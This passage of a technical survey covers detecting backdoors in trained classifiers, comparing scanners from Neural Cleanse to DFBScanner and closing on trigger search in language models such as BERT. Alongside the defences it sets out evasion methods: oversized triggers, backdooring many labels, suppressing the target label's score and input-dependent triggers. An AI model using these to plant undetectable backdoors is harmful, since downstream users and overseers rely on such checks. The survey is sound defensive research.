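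A single extreme value barely moves a median. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first label would lie only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, because its small size lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. The factor 1.4826 is 1 / 0.6745. It puts the index on the same scale as a standard deviation, because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre.

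All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. In four of the backdoored networks, the index flagged only the true target label. It also flagged one clean label in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels.

Wang and colleagues say a value above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, but that figure applies to one label, and a scan tests many. If the sizes for clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall below the threshold by chance. A network with ten clean labels would then have about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, and a network with 1,283 would average 29 false alarms. The 23 in YouTube Face are close to that, but the clean version of the same network had none, so a normal distribution can't describe both.

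### When the outlier test fails

A planted trigger can escape detection if it is large enough. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic-sign network (GTSRB) from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Once it exceeded 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the recovered trigger was about as large as those for clean labels and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because a clean label needs a larger change when the network has more labels, so larger planted triggers can still be detected. Giving every pixel of the square a random colour did not help the attacker avoid detection on any of the four networks they tried.

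The index also depends on most labels being clean. If three more labels in the ten-class example had triggers of size 16 instead of 60, 65 and 70, the median would stay at 73.5, but the MAD would rise to 14 and the index of the backdoored labels would fall from 5.2 to 2.8. If a fifth label had a trigger of size 16 instead of 72, the median would drop to 45.5 and the index to 0.7, so the network would pass.

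In the experiments, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own backdoor. The limits were three of ten labels for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. On the traffic signs, only the comparison of trigger sizes failed. The search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label, and all of these triggers were smaller than those for clean labels. Three of the four networks could hold a backdoor on every label without losing clean accuracy.

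In the comparison with the additive search PT-RED, Neural Cleanse missed most of the four-pixel and chessboard backdoors that were limited to one source class. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* reports that no threshold clearly separated the index values of the chessboard networks from those of clean networks, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. Wang and colleagues did detect a backdoor with one source class in a digit-recognition network by searching every pair of classes and applying the index to the pairs.

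### A test for the most extreme pair

PT-RED replaces the anomaly index with a test that takes the number of comparisons into account. For a ten-class network, it compares the l2 norms of the 90 recovered patterns in five steps:

1. Take the reciprocal of each norm, so that the smallest patterns have the largest values.
2. Set aside the nine largest values, because an attack on one target label can involve up to nine source classes.
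3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the other 81 values. The fit allows for the fact that step 2 has cut off the top of the range.
4. Calculate p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰, where r is the largest of all 90 values and G(r) is the share of clean pairs that the fitted curve places below r. This is the probability that the largest of 90 clean values would be at least as extreme as r.
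5. Report a backdoor if p is below 0.05, and name the pair with the largest value as the source class and target label.

The exponent makes the test stricter as the number of pairs grows. With 90 pairs, p falls below 0.05 only if fewer than about one clean pair in 1,750 would reach the largest value. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, about one label in 44 would reach an anomaly index of 2, regardless of the number of labels.

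Setting aside the nine largest values was essential. When the researchers fitted the curve to all 90, the backdoored pairs stretched it so far that their own values no longer looked extreme, and detection in the three backdoored groups fell from 92–100% to 44–52%. Even an attack on a single source class can produce several extreme values because of collateral damage.

The exact threshold mattered much less. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 increased detection of the four-pixel backdoors from 84% to 96% and left the chessboard results unchanged. It caused no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, although in theory a threshold of 0.2 should have caused about five. The clean networks had fewer extreme values than the gamma curve predicted, so the test was more conservative than intended. Other clean networks can have more extreme values than the curve predicts, as the false alarms in the later test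 by Yang and colleagues showed.

### Comparing activations instead of sizes

A verdict does not have to depend on size at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, compare two kinds of change by what they do inside the network. For each label k, their detector searches for:

- one universal perturbation that changes the prediction on images from other classes but leaves images of class k alone
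- a separate perturbation for each image from another class, which sends that image to k.

If k is the target label of a backdoor, the universal and per-image searches should find the same shortcut, and the changes they find should excite the same neurons. In a clean network, images of a dog and a ship need different changes to be classified as a cat, and neither change has to resemble the universal one.

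The detector applies both changes to each image and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. In the illustrated examples, the similarities were concentrated near 1 for the target label and spread around 0 for other labels. The detector flags a label if a chosen percentile of its similarities, such as the median, exceeds a threshold.

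With a threshold of 0.7 and two to five clean images per class, the detector correctly classified 84 of 85 clean networks and 82 of 85 backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 54 of the clean networks and 48 of the backdoored ones. This is an unusually poor result for Neural Cleanse, which gave false alarms on 36% of clean networks here and 16% in the PT-RED experiment.

Weak backdoors were harder to detect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 when the backdoors' average attack success rate was 99%, but 0.82 when the average was 30%.

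The group also built a detector that needs no real images. It starts from random noise, searches for a change that activates the second-to-last layer as strongly as possible, and checks whether one label's score rises sharply. Its AUC was 0.99 on a small set of ten backdoored and ten clean networks.

### The cost of searching every label

Searching for triggers takes far more computing time than applying any of these tests. On YouTube Face, Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. For the face networks with 2,622 labels, a full scan could take 17 days. Searching every pair of classes takes even longer, since a network with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs. On ten classes, PT-RED's pair searches were no slower than pooled ones because each used fewer images. But the pair searches lose that advantage when there are many classes and the pooled search uses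 only a small sample of the images.

Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping most searches early. Each search finds a rough trigger within a few iterations and spends most of its time refining it. They therefore ran every search on YouTube Face for about ten iterations, then finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and for 100 labels chosen at random, which they used to estimate the normal spread. The whole scan took 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full scan. The target label's index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan, and the number of falsely flagged labels fell from 23 to nine.

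This shortcut fails if the target label's trigger is still large when labels are selected. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* with a 14-class network from TrojAI. After ten steps, the target label's trigger was larger than most of the others, so a scan that kept only the best five labels dropped it. Across the first four rounds of TrojAI, scans with early selection correctly classified only 58% of networks on average.

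### K-Arm's selection

K-Arm, the scanner that Shen and colleagues propose, keeps revising its choice of labels. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each "arm" is a label or a pair of classes:

1. Run two short rounds of Neural Cleanse's search for every arm. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on 99% of the images, or after ten passes through the data.
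2. Score each arm by adding the speed at which its trigger has shrunk so far to 100,000 divided by its current size.
3. Continue with the highest-scoring arm 70% of the time, and with a random arm otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a trigger is small enough or the time runs out.

Speed matters most at the start, when all the triggers are large, because the size term is then small. It adds 50 to the score for a trigger of 2,000 pixels and 500 for one of 200 pixels. A clean label's trigger may shrink quickly at first and then stall, so its score drops and the method switches to another label. Shen and colleagues tracked this process in 400 backdoored networks. The target label had the smallest trigger in 60% to 70% of them after the first two rounds, and eventually in about 90%.

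K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size limit, rather than using an outlier test. Shen and colleagues set this limit at 300 pixels for TrojAI and 350 for ImageNet. The limit has to suit the kind of network being scanned.

With thousands of arms, even two rounds per arm take too long, so K-Arm rules out most of them before searching. A poisoned picture of a car still looks like a car but carries the target label, so the network learns a weak link between car features and that label. This raises the label's score on clean cars too. K-Arm keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. For a pair, the target label must rank in the top quarter on at least 90% of the source class's images. On ImageNet, this step leaves 20 of 1,000 labels.

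In TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, Neural Cleanse would have needed more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per network. K-Arm's selection reduced this to between 1,624 and 1,957 seconds, and ruling out labels first reduced it to between 111 and 166 seconds. On ImageNet networks whose trigger worked on all classes, the time fell from 221,000 seconds to 224. K-Arm gave the right verdict on all 14 of these networks, while Neural Cleanse was right on 71%.

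An attacker who knows about the first step can train the network to keep the target label's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 networks. This reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%, a loss that a user would probably notice.

Searching less thoroughly can make detection more accurate. In TrojAI's first round, K-Arm classified 90% of networks correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Neural Cleanse continuing to optimise triggers for clean labels until some are as small as planted ones.

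### Small triggers in networks nobody attacked

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round had a natural trigger that was hard to distinguish from a planted one. The networks classified synthetic objects that resemble traffic signs. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, the scanner that starts from suspicious neurons, recovered a patch that resembled one sign's symbol and made the network misclassify the other sign as that one. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor in this clean network.

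The same thing happens with photographs. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels made a clean ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch covered only about 1% of the picture and contained something like a junco's eye and beak.

A scanner that accepts larger triggers finds more natural ones. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a low size limit would have missed some of them. But with the limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. False alarms are also more likely when there are few clean images, because a change is more likely to work on all of them by chance. The fourth round supplied only two to five images per class, and ABS had its highest false-alarm rate there.

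Tao and colleagues found at least one natural trigger no larger than the corresponding planted trigger in each of the 56 normally trained models they studied. For 20 CIFAR-10 networks, they looked for a patch that sends images from every class to one label. The best patch for each network worked on 88% of test images on average, and on at least 75% in every case. Warps were the exception, with an average success rate of 31.5%.

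The training data seem to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues computed triggers on three networks and tested them on other networks with different designs but the same training data. Most of these triggers still worked on more than 70% of images. The researchers suspect that the networks had all learned the same misleading details from the data.

A small trigger does not prove tampering. It may be small because two classes look alike, or because a simple feature in the training data happens to predict one class.

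Searching for a trigger in the opposite direction can separate the two cases. If classes A and B look alike, small patches should turn A into B and B into A. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so the reverse trigger should be much larger. K-Arm can compare the two directions for each pair, which raised its accuracy in TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 from 75–80% to 89–91% but made the scan take about twice as long.

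### Ex-Ray's comparison of features

Ex-Ray takes a trigger that another scanner has recovered for a source class V and a target label T, and checks whether the trigger relies on the features that normally distinguish T from V. If so, the trigger is probably natural.

The comparison takes place in one of the network's inner layers. The output of this layer consists of feature maps, each of which records where in the image a particular feature appears. Ex-Ray then proceeds as follows:

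1. Find the smallest set of feature maps that separates the two classes. Swapping these maps between an image of V and an image of T has to swap their labels too.
2. Find the smallest set that separates images of V from the same images with the trigger, again by swapping.
3. Measure how much the two sets overlap.

Each set is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature map, where values in between mix the two images' maps. Writing M₁ for the mask from step 1 and M₂ for the mask from step 2, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural if

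Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five feature maps and M₁ is (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0). For a trigger with M₂ = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the overlap is 2 and the smaller mask also adds up to 2, so the ratio is 1 and the trigger looks natural. For one with M₂ = (0, 0.5, 1, 0, 1), the overlap is 0.5 and both masks add up to 2.5. The ratio is only 0.2, which suggests a planted trigger.

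The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the label by hiding features of V as well as by adding features of T. Copying maps only from T to V would miss the hidden features. The search for a mask can find different but equally good sets of maps, so Ex-Ray adds a functional check. If each mask works in place of the other on more than 80% of the images, the trigger counts as natural even when the overlap is small.

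Liu, Shen and colleagues applied this check to the triggers that ABS had recovered:

| Networks | Backdoors detected by ABS | After Ex-Ray | False alarms from ABS | After Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, image filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, image filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
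| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the true detections. A simpler check, which measured the l2 distance between the activations of triggered images and those of class T, did worse. On the round 2 polygons, it kept 188 detections but left 93 false alarms.

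A third of the networks in the round 2 polygon test had backdoors, which is probably far more than a user would meet in practice. If only one network in 100 had a backdoor and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alarms from ABS alone would be correct, compared with about 17% of those from ABS with Ex-Ray.

Ex-Ray also depends on the scanner that supplies the trigger. *UMA* later tested ABS combined with Ex-Ray on backdoored networks that had been deliberately kept close to clean ones. The combination missed 87% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the dataset, probably because ABS looks for a few neurons that react strongly and these backdoors affected many neurons slightly.

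### Suppressing the target class first

Zhao, Li and Chen (2024), in *UMA*, change the network before they search it. UMA stands for unlearning-based model ablation. What the network unlearns here is an ordinary class, so that a search for a trigger can no longer exploit that class's normal features. For each label k, the method works in three stages:

1. Retrain a copy of the network until its score for k on clean images of k is as low as it normally is on other classes. The training also keeps the copy's outputs on other classes close to the original ones. The first 40% to 50% of the layers stay fixed, to protect a possible backdoor.
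2. Search the copy for a mask and a pattern that send images from other classes to k. The search adjusts the weight of the size penalty to keep the success rate between 60% and 90%.
3. Try the recovered trigger on a separate clean network, which the defender trains roughly from scratch. If it works on 30% or more of the images there, treat it as natural.

The success rate can differ between labels, so comparing them by mask size alone would no longer be fair. UMA divides the success rate by the mask size and applies a modified anomaly index to the result, with the same threshold of 2.

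The transfer test in stage 3 fits the finding by Tao and colleagues that natural triggers often work on other networks trained on the same data. A backdoor that exists only in the suspect network should not transfer. However, the defender needs enough clean images to train the second network, so someone with only a handful cannot use the test.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated UMA on 1,000 networks from a 2022 competition whose backdoors were designed to be hard to detect. UMA's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Neural Cleanse, 0.52 for ABS with Ex-Ray and 0.50 for K-Arm. On one CIFAR-10 network, UMA took 195 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 800.

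They also removed parts of the method in a test with five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, ranging from large patches to image filters:

| Version | Missed backdoors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 45.2% | 24% |
| With the class suppressed | 7.6% | 24% |
| With the class suppressed and the transfer test | 14.8% | 6.4% |

Suppressing the class helped the search find far more planted triggers but did not reduce false alarms. The transfer test removed most of the false alarms but doubled the number of missed backdoors, perhaps because some recovered triggers mixed the planted pattern with ordinary features of the class. Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization, the penalty on class features described earlier, serves the same purpose during the search and leaves the network unchanged.

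### Whether to repair natural triggers

Ex-Ray and UMA treat natural triggers as false alarms. Liu and colleagues argue that such triggers are inevitable when classes resemble each other, so users should not blame the network or its maker. They would discard a network with a planted backdoor but cautiously continue to use one with a natural trigger. They also suggest that publishers state how similar a model's classes are, so that users know what to expect.

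Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones. They compare triggers to software vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit whether someone introduced them deliberately or by mistake. To find a natural trigger, an attacker needs only a copy of the network and a few images, and does not have to tamper with the training data.

The origin of a trigger matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier. For someone about to install the network in a car, a sticker that makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is dangerous whether or not someone planted the trigger.

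Repair works against some natural triggers. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network against patch triggers, generating new ones repeatedly during training. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replaced half of the picture with an image from another class still worked every time. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the anomaly index wrongly flagged some labels in YouTube Face and Trojan Square, and repairing them reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. A defender who plans to repair the network anyway therefore loses little accuracy by treating a natural trigger as a planted one.

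## Triggers that are neither sparse nor small

Some triggers change the whole image by a large amount. A photo filter can shift every colour, and a warp can move every outline. People may not get suspicious, because the picture still shows the same objects. A search for triggers that change few pixels or make a small total change may miss these triggers. Researchers have therefore tried measuring trigger size in other ways, such as by the settings of a filter or by activity inside the network.

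### Why the size bound stops helping

Suppose the trigger is a filter that darkens every pixel by 20%. On a mid-grey 32 × 32 colour image, each of the 3,072 values falls from 0.5 to 0.4. This change affects all 1,024 pixels and has an l1 norm of 307 and an l2 norm of 5.5. In one set of PT-RED's test networks, clean pairs of classes needed a perturbation with an l2 norm of only 1.24 on average, so knowing that the target label needs at most 5.5 does not help to identify it.

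Neural Cleanse's stamping formula can produce this filter with a black pattern and a mask value of 0.2 everywhere. The mask then has an l1 norm of 205, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 patch. The formula can't produce a filter that increases contrast, because it can only move pixels towards a fixed colour.

A warp changes pixels most where the picture has sharp edges, and it leaves a blank picture unchanged. If it moves a vertical edge between black and white by half a pixel, a column of 32 pixels changes by 0.5 in all three colours. The l2 norm of that change alone is 4.9.

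An input-dependent trigger has a different pattern for each image. The best-known example is the input-aware dynamic attack (IAD), published by Nguyen and Tran in 2020. According to *BAN*, they tested whether a trigger made for one image could be reused on another. If it can't, the planted trigger is not a universal perturbation, and the size bound doesn't apply to a search for one.

An input-dependent trigger can even be small. BppAttack reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. With 32 levels instead of 256, rounding moves each value by at most about four of the original levels, so the l2 norm is below 0.9 on a 32 × 32 image. But the rounding errors differ from image to image, so no fixed pattern reproduces them.

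A pixel search may still succeed if the network has learned a smaller shortcut, as when DualTanh detected WaNet's warps, but the defender can't rely on that.

### Limiting the filter instead of the image change

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, proposed searching for a filter directly. Their adversarial filter is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. These weights form a small array w, called the kernel. The search maximises

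L(f(x), f(x + w∗x)), subject to ‖w‖ ≤ ε

where w∗x is the filtered image and L grows as the new prediction moves away from the original one. The limit ε applies to the l2 norm of the kernel or to its largest entry. For the 20% darkening, the kernel has a single non-zero weight of −0.2, so its l2 norm is 0.2 whatever the picture.

The detector computes a perturbation on one image, applies it to the others and measures how often their predictions move to the same label. In a backdoored network, perturbations should transfer between images more easily than in a clean network, and the predictions should move mostly to the target label. The detector repeats this test at several perturbation strengths and combines the scores using a simple classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored.

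Adversarial filters detected backdoored networks with an AUC of 0.92 in a very small test on ten CIFAR-10 networks, half of which had a backdoor triggered by Instagram's Gotham filter. On the much larger TrojAI sets, the full detector, which also used sparse perturbations, had an AUC of 0.86 for filter triggers in round 2 and 0.79 in round 3. It did better on polygon patches, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90 in the same rounds.

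A single kernel treats every part of the picture alike, so it can't reproduce a warp that pushes one corner left and another right.

### FeatureRE: limiting the activations

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* introduces FeatureRE, a method that looks for regularity inside the network. A filter or warp alters each picture differently, but the network has to give them all the same label. The researchers therefore expected some neurons to take nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the picture contains.

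In a layer with three neurons, a trigger might always set the third to 5 while the first two still vary with the picture. The activations of triggered images would then all lie on a flat surface at height 5, which the researchers call a hyperplane. They found roughly this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including ones with filter, warp and input-dependent triggers.

FeatureRE splits the network after its last convolutional layer. Call the first part A and the rest B. The search trains an image-editing network F to apply the trigger, and learns a mask m that selects neurons. It minimises

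ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·a + m·c))

where a = A(x) is the list of activations for a clean image and c is the average of A(F(x)) over the edited images. In other words, it overwrites the selected neurons with their typical triggered values and checks whether the network predicts t. Three limits apply:

- The edited image must stay close to the original in mean squared error.
- The selected neurons must have similar values on all edited images.
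- The mask may cover only about 5% of the activations.

The method reports a backdoor if the overwritten activations produce the target label more than 80% of the time. With ten clean images per class, its average detection accuracy was 93% across digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it detected 18 of 20 filter backdoors and 19 of 20 IAD backdoors. ABS detected 13 filter backdoors and 3 IAD backdoors, while K-Arm detected no filter backdoors and 2 IAD backdoors.

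This result depends on the trigger's features being separate from ordinary ones. When the researchers trained networks to mix the two, detection accuracy fell to 65%. But the mixing also lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary BadNets attack, and the attack success rate to 93.7%, compared with almost 100%. FeatureRE still limits how much the pixels can change, though loosely.

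### UNICORN: searching for the space as well

A wave pattern across a picture changes nearly every pixel, but it takes up only one or two entries in a list of the picture's frequencies. A trigger that is large in pixels can therefore be small in another representation. *UNICORN* searches for such a representation at the same time as the trigger. It writes the triggered image as

x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·Δ)

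Here P is a neural network that converts the image to the new representation, and Q is a second network that converts it back. The search optimises P, Q, the mask m and the pattern Δ together. It requires Q(P(x)) to stay close to x so that the conversion alone barely changes the image. If P and Q each left the image unchanged, the formula would be the same as Neural Cleanse's.

The search also limits the mask to 10% of the new representation and requires the triggered image to look similar to the original. Another constraint, similar to FeatureRE's, requires the model to still predict the target label when some activations from a triggered image are combined with the remaining activations from a different clean image.

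UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of test images across eight kinds of trigger and nine network designs. With one of these designs on CIFAR-10, its success rates for three Instagram filters were 95% to 98%, compared with 64% to 74% for Neural Cleanse. For WaNet, UNICORN's success rate was almost 100% and Neural Cleanse's was 62%.

Both the transformation and the constraint on activations contributed to UNICORN's success rate. Without the constraint, its average success rate on another design fell from 94% to 65%. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised the success rate for one filter from 64% to only 70%, because the formula still operated on pixels. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

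### BTI-DBF: isolating ordinary features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN try to identify the backdoor's features without having seen the trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reverse the order. The defender has clean images, so their method, BTI-DBF, begins with the features that the network needs to classify those correctly:

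1. Learn a mask m over the activations so that the network classifies clean images correctly using the selected features, and incorrectly using only the rest.
2. Train an image-editing network that leaves the selected features nearly unchanged but alters the rest as much as possible, within a limit on the change to the image.

Neither step uses a target label, so the defender runs a single search instead of scanning all labels. The defender can then feed the edited images to the suspect network and see which label it predicts most often. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

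Xu and colleagues tested whether each method identified the correct target label. They used ten networks for each of six attacks and ran every method five times per network. BTI-DBF was correct in at least 98% of runs for each attack. On the IAD attack, FeatureRE was correct in 22% of runs and UNICORN in 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Later tests were less favourable. *BAN* points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so it can select nearly every feature and leave almost none in which to look for a backdoor. In one network with a patch backdoor, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The original BTI-DBF flagged only five of 20 networks with a BadNets patch, seven of 20 with a WaNet warp and none of 20 with a Blend backdoor. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised these figures to 18, 18 and 20.

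The two papers measure success differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. *REFINE* (2025) also reports mixed results. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but the pattern it produced for a Blend backdoor differed greatly from the planted one.

### BAN: adding noise to the neurons

BAN perturbs the network rather than the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to cause the most errors on clean images. These errors should spread over many labels in a clean network, but in a backdoored network the perturbation can activate the shortcut to the target label, so more of the misclassified images receive that label.

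The noise alone gave variable results, so BAN also learns a feature mask, as BTI-DBF does, but adds the size penalty. It then runs the disturbed network on the features outside the mask. If the wrong predictions concentrate on one label, BAN reports a backdoor. The defender gets a verdict and a target label, but no trigger to stamp on images.

BAN also needs no scan over labels. It took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF, and 19 minutes on 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 97 minutes. Its reported average detection rate was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's.

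Another attack, SSDT, uses a trigger that varies with the image and works only on chosen source classes. Its features stay close to ordinary ones, which undermines the separation that FeatureRE relies on. In tests on 20 networks with this backdoor, Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none, while BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF flagged all 20.

### Searches tuned to one family of triggers

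A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger could run several specialised searches. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show how much the choice of search matters. For each type of trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Scanner | Patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
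| ABS, patch settings | 93% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter settings | 80% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

With its filter settings, ABS searches for a linear transformation of the image. This suits the Nashville filter, which rescales colour values, but not the Toaster filter, so even filter triggers vary too much for one simple formula to cover them all.

BEAGLE uses examples of an attack to tune its search for triggers. It starts with about ten images that carry a trigger, perhaps saved after someone noticed strange errors, and separates each into a clean image and a trigger. It then summarises the triggers' typical properties and, when scanning other networks, penalises candidate triggers that depart from them.

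For triggers that transform the whole image, BEAGLE calculates each new pixel from the surrounding 3 × 3 block. Unlike an adversarial filter, BEAGLE can use different weights at every position, so it can approximate a warp. Adding this search to ABS reduced the number of missed WaNet backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 25 to 3, out of 30.

BEAGLE can help someone who has only downloaded a network if an analyst has already examined the same type of attack on other networks.

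### The cost of a wider search

A wider search space reaches more backdoors but, like a better optimiser, it can also make clean labels easier to reach.

Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in their WaNet test on CIFAR-10. With BEAGLE's more flexible search, the average success rate of recovered triggers rose from 42% to 94% on backdoored networks, but also from 20% to 80% on clean ones. ABS flags a network as backdoored when this rate reaches 88%, so only one of 30 clean networks caused a false alarm, but the clean average was only 8 percentage points below the threshold.

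FeatureRE's limit on the image change involves the same trade-off. In a test on 20 networks with IAD backdoors and 20 clean ones, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.35 reduced missed backdoors from two to none but increased false alarms from none to three.

The tests in *BAN* allow a broader comparison, covering three network designs on CIFAR-10. The table below shows how many networks each method flagged, out of 60 in each row. The results for BTI-DBF are from its corrected version.

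| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| WaNet warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD, input-dependent | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

UNICORN found many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but it also flagged a third of the clean networks. In the UNICORN paper's test, it flagged one of 20 clean networks. UNICORN reports a backdoor whenever a recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images, without comparing labels. A flexible image-editing network may reach that rate on a label with no backdoor by finding a natural trigger.

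FeatureRE and UNICORN also missed more plain patches than Neural Cleanse. BAN suggests that a patch affects the network's later features less than a warp does, so searches designed for prominent features can overlook it. A defender who replaced Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE or UNICORN would therefore miss some of the triggers that are easier to detect.

BAN had the best results in every row, with no false alarms. This may be because it doesn't search for an image change, so a clean network has fewer ways to look backdoored. But BAN's developers ran these tests, and they used only one dataset.

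### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*InverTune*, a 2025 defence for CLIP, optimises its mask and pattern against the model's internal representation of images. The paper says this can reconstruct even global transformations, usually within a few hundred steps. For a warp, the search would have to find a fixed pattern that has a similar effect on that representation.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that trigger inversion still assumes the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, an assumption that complex or adaptive triggers may violate. It adds that inversion can perform poorly when several triggers share a target label.

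Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, avoid searching for a trigger. Their detector, DFBScanner, examines only the weights of the network's final layer, which calculates the score for label k as

zₖ = wₖ·f(x) + bₖ

where f(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers. Training on poisoned images has to make the target label's score exceed all the others whenever the trigger is present. It can do this by aligning the target's weights wₜ with the trigger's features or by raising its constant bₜ. Either change may leave a visible trace, whether the trigger was a patch, a filter or a warp.

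The trace varies between networks. In some, the target label had the largest average weight. In one with a Blend backdoor, it had the largest constant instead, and in others only the shape of the weight distribution looked unusual. DFBScanner therefore combines several measurements and compares the result with the scores expected from clean networks.

On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks with 20 types of trigger, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. It needed no images and took about a millisecond per network, whereas Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a network with 250 classes. DFBScanner identifies the likely target label, but a defender who wants to see the trigger or retrain the network against it still has to search for it.

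## Searching for triggers in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The trigger may be an inserted word, phrase or sentence. The target may be a label, such as "positive" for a film review, or a text that the model writes. Trigger inversion must therefore find words instead of pixel changes, but gradient descent cannot change a word by a small amount.

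### Counting tokens and measuring distances

For text, the number of inserted tokens serves as the l0 norm. The phrase "Tell me seriously" has a size of 3, regardless of how much its words affect the model.

The l2 norm applies to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. In the language model BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers. The l2 norm of the difference between two embeddings gives the distance between the tokens. The model's computation after this conversion is smooth, so a defender can use gradients to search the space of embeddings, much as PT-RED uses them to search pixel values.

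Any set of pixel values makes an image, but only 30,522 points in BERT's embedding space are tokens, so a gradient search will usually end somewhere between them. Liu, Shen and colleagues, who presented the scanner *PICCOLO* in 2022, give an example from a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found a vector that flipped the model's output on all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only 25% of them. Nobody can type the vector into a prompt, so finding it does not prove that any words would trigger the backdoor.

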